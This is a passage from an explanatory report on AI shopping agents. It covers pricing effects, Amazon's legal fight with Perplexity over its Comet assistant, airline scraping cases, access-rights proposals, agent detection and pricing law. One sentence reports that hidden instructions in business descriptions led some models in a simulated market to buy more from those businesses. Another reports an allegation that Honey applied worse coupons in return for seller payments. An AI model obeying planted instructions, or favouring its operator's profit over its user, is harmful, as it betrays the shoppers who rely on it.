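| Hotel with avoidable extras | With an agent | $90 | $100 |
| | Without | $110 | $100 |
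| Five sellers, no fees | Compares prices | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| | Picks at random | 0.77 | 1.00 |

With separate prices, competing hotels would charge guests with agents the full $100 for the room and the others $80 plus the extras, so neither group would subsidise the other. In the market without fees, sellers would compete for the buyers who compare and charge the others the most they would pay. A ban on charging the two groups differently would therefore protect people without agents in the market without fees but hurt them in the hotel market.

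Some consumers can gain while others lose even when they all have agents. In Guo and colleagues' model, everyone uses the same kind of AI. When an agent raises the better product's price and lowers the other's, people who already bought the cheaper product can't lose, because they can still buy it for less than before, but people who used to buy the better one may lose.

The size of these effects depends on how many people have agents. Huang and Xiao tested only a market in which half of renters had one. If about 0.05% of hotel guests had agents, matching agents' share of Stripe's orders over the 2025 Black Friday weekend, the hotel's room rate would rise by one cent. If half of guests had agents, it would rise by $10, unless hotels stopped charging for the extras, as many of the simulated car-rental sellers did with their fees.

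## May sellers block buying agents or charge them different prices?

The hotels and car-rental firms in the last section couldn't tell which customers had agents. A seller that can identify agents may refuse them, slow them down or show them different prices.

Suppose 100 people want headphones that cost a shop $60. The shop charges $100 and a rival charges $90, but only the 30 people with buying agents find the rival. If the shop can't recognise agents, it can keep its price and lose those 30 customers, earning $2,800, or charge everyone $89 and earn $2,900. It cuts the price, and the other 70 people save $11 each without comparing prices. If the shop can recognise agents, it charges their users $89 and everyone else $100, so it earns $3,670 and the other 70 people no longer save anything.

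Blocking agents makes sense only if enough of their owners come back to buy in person. Each owner who does brings in $40, compared with $29 through an agent, so more than 72.5% must return. If the shop also earns $5 from ads shown to each in-person buyer, the threshold falls to about 64%. Sellers therefore have more reason to block agents if their customers would come anyway or if they earn a lot from advertising, and both are true of Amazon.

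### Amazon against Perplexity

In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can shop. On Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (9th Cir. 2026).

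Browsers send each site a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software. A string identifying Perplexity's assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. According to Amazon's account in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

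Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the central question was whether a customer's permission was enough for an agent to use the site, or whether Amazon's refusal overrode it. In March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and granted an injunction. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

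In August, the appeals court set aside the injunction. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person or a company, not software. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Amazon sent the pages to the customer's computer, and Perplexity received only screenshots. The judges concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's system, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the act could expose customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

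The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them, left other kinds of claims open, and noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. On 10 September 2026, the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse users saw a popup saying an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court in an amended complaint. Both moves rely on contract law. Since few shops want to sue their own customers, the terms may mainly serve to justify a technical block.

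### Security, terms and advertising

Amazon argues that agents pose a security risk because they handle customers' passwords. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Perplexity says its users' credentials stay on their own devices (Insurance Journal, 2025).

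The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. But in Microsoft's simulated market, hidden instructions in business descriptions led some models to buy more from those businesses. An agent with access to a real account could do more damage than making a bad purchase.

In discussing its terms of use, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares them to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout. Perplexity's Comet seems closer to Safari, since it runs on the customer's machine. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and holds the customer's password would be closer to the delivery app. The judges left open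 whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering the site itself.

Amazon also argues that agents make shopping worse, because they may miss the best price or delivery option and ignore the personal recommendations on its pages. The first complaint is plausible, given how often agents failed in Visa's test. But the customer chose to use the agent, and the court doubted that customers would blame Amazon for the agent's mistakes. Many people might prefer an agent that ignores a seller's recommendations.

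Perplexity responds that Amazon cares more about serving ads than about making shopping easier. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake, since targeted ads don't work if no person sees them. Amazon also has its own tools, including the assistant Rufus and "Buy For Me", which shops across other brands. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst quoted by Digiday, thinks that if AI shopping is the future, Amazon wants to build it itself. These interests don't disprove the security argument, but they give Amazon a reason to block even a perfectly safe agent.

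### Airlines and the companies that read their fares

Ryanair has been fighting automated access for much longer. In September 2020, it sued Booking.com for screen-scraping, or using software to copy information from web pages. Almost four years later, a Delaware jury unanimously found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025). The district court then overturned the verdict because Ryanair hadn't proved the $5,000 in losses that a civil claim requires.

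The same court also held that once a site's owner has sent someone a cease-and-desist letter, the act forbids that person to view even information that anyone could get with a free account. Ryanair appealed on the question of losses, and Booking.com asked the appeals court to find that it had never broken the law. If other courts follow the Delaware reading, an agent that runs on a company's servers will be in a weaker legal position than a browser on the customer's laptop doing the same shopping.

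Ryanair is also suing the travel agency eDreams in Ireland. *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court* (Corry, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Irish High Court rejected eDreams's challenge to its jurisdiction, so the case will go on. Booking.com, Lastminute and Kiwi have agreed to Ryanair's "transparency standards". Ryanair says it is protecting travellers from agencies that overcharge. That concern is fair when an intermediary resells tickets at a markup, but weaker when an agent pays the airline's own price from the traveller's account.

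United announced its ban on agents on 11 November 2026. The Amazon ruling in August probably doesn't prevent such a ban, since it left terms of service alone.

### A right to send someone else

Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that US law has long neglected help for consumers. In the 1930s, Congress guaranteed unions access to workers and stockbrokers access to the exchanges. It protected shoppers by banning unfair and deceptive practices, but gave them no right to bring in a helper.

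Two of his examples are direct predecessors of today's buying agents. PriceZombie compared prices and advised shoppers on whether to wait. Amazon cut off its data after realising that PriceZombie showed past prices, and the startup reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days and soon closed. AutoSlash rebooked people's rental cars when the price fell, but had to stop after leading rental companies denied it access in 2012. These cases suggest that sellers are especially hostile to tools that help buyers wait for a lower price.

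Van Loo thinks many of the security arguments are pretexts, because companies often give some third parties access while blocking those that might send customers elsewhere. This is good evidence of mixed motives, though a company could also have reasons to trust its partners more than strangers.

Sellers have better grounds to refuse agents that put their operators' profits ahead of buyers' interests. Honey, a popular shopping app, promised to look for coupons, but a lawsuit alleges that it applied worse ones in return for payments from sellers. Travel sites have charged commissions of 15% or more. One study that Van Loo cites estimates that American Airlines lost $35 million to $40 million in three months when a fee dispute took its flights off Expedia and Orbitz. An agent company that controlled access to as many customers as those sites could demand similar fees, and sellers would pass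 some of the cost on to buyers.

Van Loo therefore wants agents to have access but also to owe their users loyalty, as many states now require of mortgage brokers. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) goes further and treats access as a matter of personal liberty. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would let an Amazon customer designate an agent, and would ban large platforms from offering assistants that secretly serve the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. A right of access protects buyers less if the seller can quote the agent a higher price.

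### Can a site tell an agent from a person?

Sites can most easily recognise agents that identify themselves. An agent can put its name in the user-agent string, but any program can copy another's string. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The agent's maker signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, works this way. Sites can also use a robots.txt file to ask unwanted bots to stay away. Amazon's file lists bots from Meta, Google and others, but bots can ignore it.

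A site has to look at behavior or internet addresses to find agents that don't identify themselves. Ryanair built a machine-learning program to block travel sites this way. Comet is harder to spot by address because it uses the customer's own connection. Amazon detected it in August 2025, but only until the next update. In Visa's index, 23% of merchants said they could tell AI traffic from human traffic, but the figure doesn't show how often they were right.

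Mistaking people for agents is a bigger problem while agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 visitors are agents, and its detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of people. It flags 90 agents and 99 people, so more than half of the visitors the site blocks or charges extra are human. If agents made up a fifth of visitors, the same detector would flag 1,800 agents and 80 people.

A shop that charges agents more gives their makers a reason to stop signing requests, while a discount gives them a reason to sign. People also can't easily claim the discount without using an agent. Signatures can therefore support a discount for agents much better than a surcharge. A shop that sells inside an assistant, as Target does in ChatGPT, doesn't need signatures for either because it knows where every order comes from.

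### Which pricing rules cover an agent?

Suppose a shop sells a coffee machine for $100 but quotes an agent $105. It might do this because the purchase history of the agent's user suggests they will pay it, or it might charge every agent $105. Rules on personalised prices deal mainly with the first case.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires sellers to put a notice beside any price that an algorithm set using the consumer's personal data. Personal data means information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but exempts dynamic pricing that isn't personalised. The FTC's 2026 proposed policy also concerns personalised prices that sellers don't disclose.

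Britain has no equivalent duty. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading practices, and its competition authority accepts dynamic pricing if sellers are open about it. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing software that several firms share and that uses competitors' data. The earlier discussion of German petrol stations covered the role of such software in keeping prices high.

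| Rule | $105 because of the owner's history | $105 for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure law | Covered: the shop must show the notice | Probably not covered |
| EU directive | Covered: the shop must tell the buyer | Unclear |
| FTC proposal | Covered in principle if undisclosed | Unclear |
| British law | Only if the price is misleading | Only if the price is misleading |
| California's AB 325 | Only if firms misuse a shared tool | Only if firms misuse a shared tool |

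These are interpretations of rules that lawmakers wrote with human shoppers in mind. None of the rules caps the price or specifically forbids a surcharge on agents. The bills that at least 30 states considered in 2026 raise the same question of whether "personal data" includes the fact that a visitor is software.

Even where a rule applies, the notice may not reach the buyer. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) points out that disclosure laws assume a person is thinking about the purchase at some point. An agent that completes the whole purchase may never mention the notice to its owner. But it could also use the notice better than most people do, by checking the price again without an account or going to another shop. Busch's *Consumer Law for AI Agents* examines whether EU consumer law is ready for such "Custobots".

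### Has anyone measured a different price for agents?

No published study appears to have measured a real shop quoting agents a different price from people. The documented disputes are about sellers refusing agents, and the price differences in earlier sections come from theory and simulation. This doesn't show that shops treat agents equally, since few agents have bought anything so far and sellers have no reason to announce a surcharge.

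A researcher could test this fairly simply by opening the same product page at the same moment with an agent that identifies itself and with an ordinary browser, and doing so many times. Some pairs would differ by chance because prices change between the two visits, as in the 2016 Consumer Reports test, where 42 of 372 paired searches disagreed. If 42 pairs differed in the new test and shops treated both visitors alike, the agent should get the higher price in about half of them, and in 28 or more only about 2% of the time.

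A second agent that identifies itself as an ordinary browser would show whether the shop was reacting to the agent's name or its behavior. The researcher would also have to record the prices quoted rather than the prices paid, because an agent that overlooks a cheaper listing pays more even when the shop quotes it the same prices as other customers.
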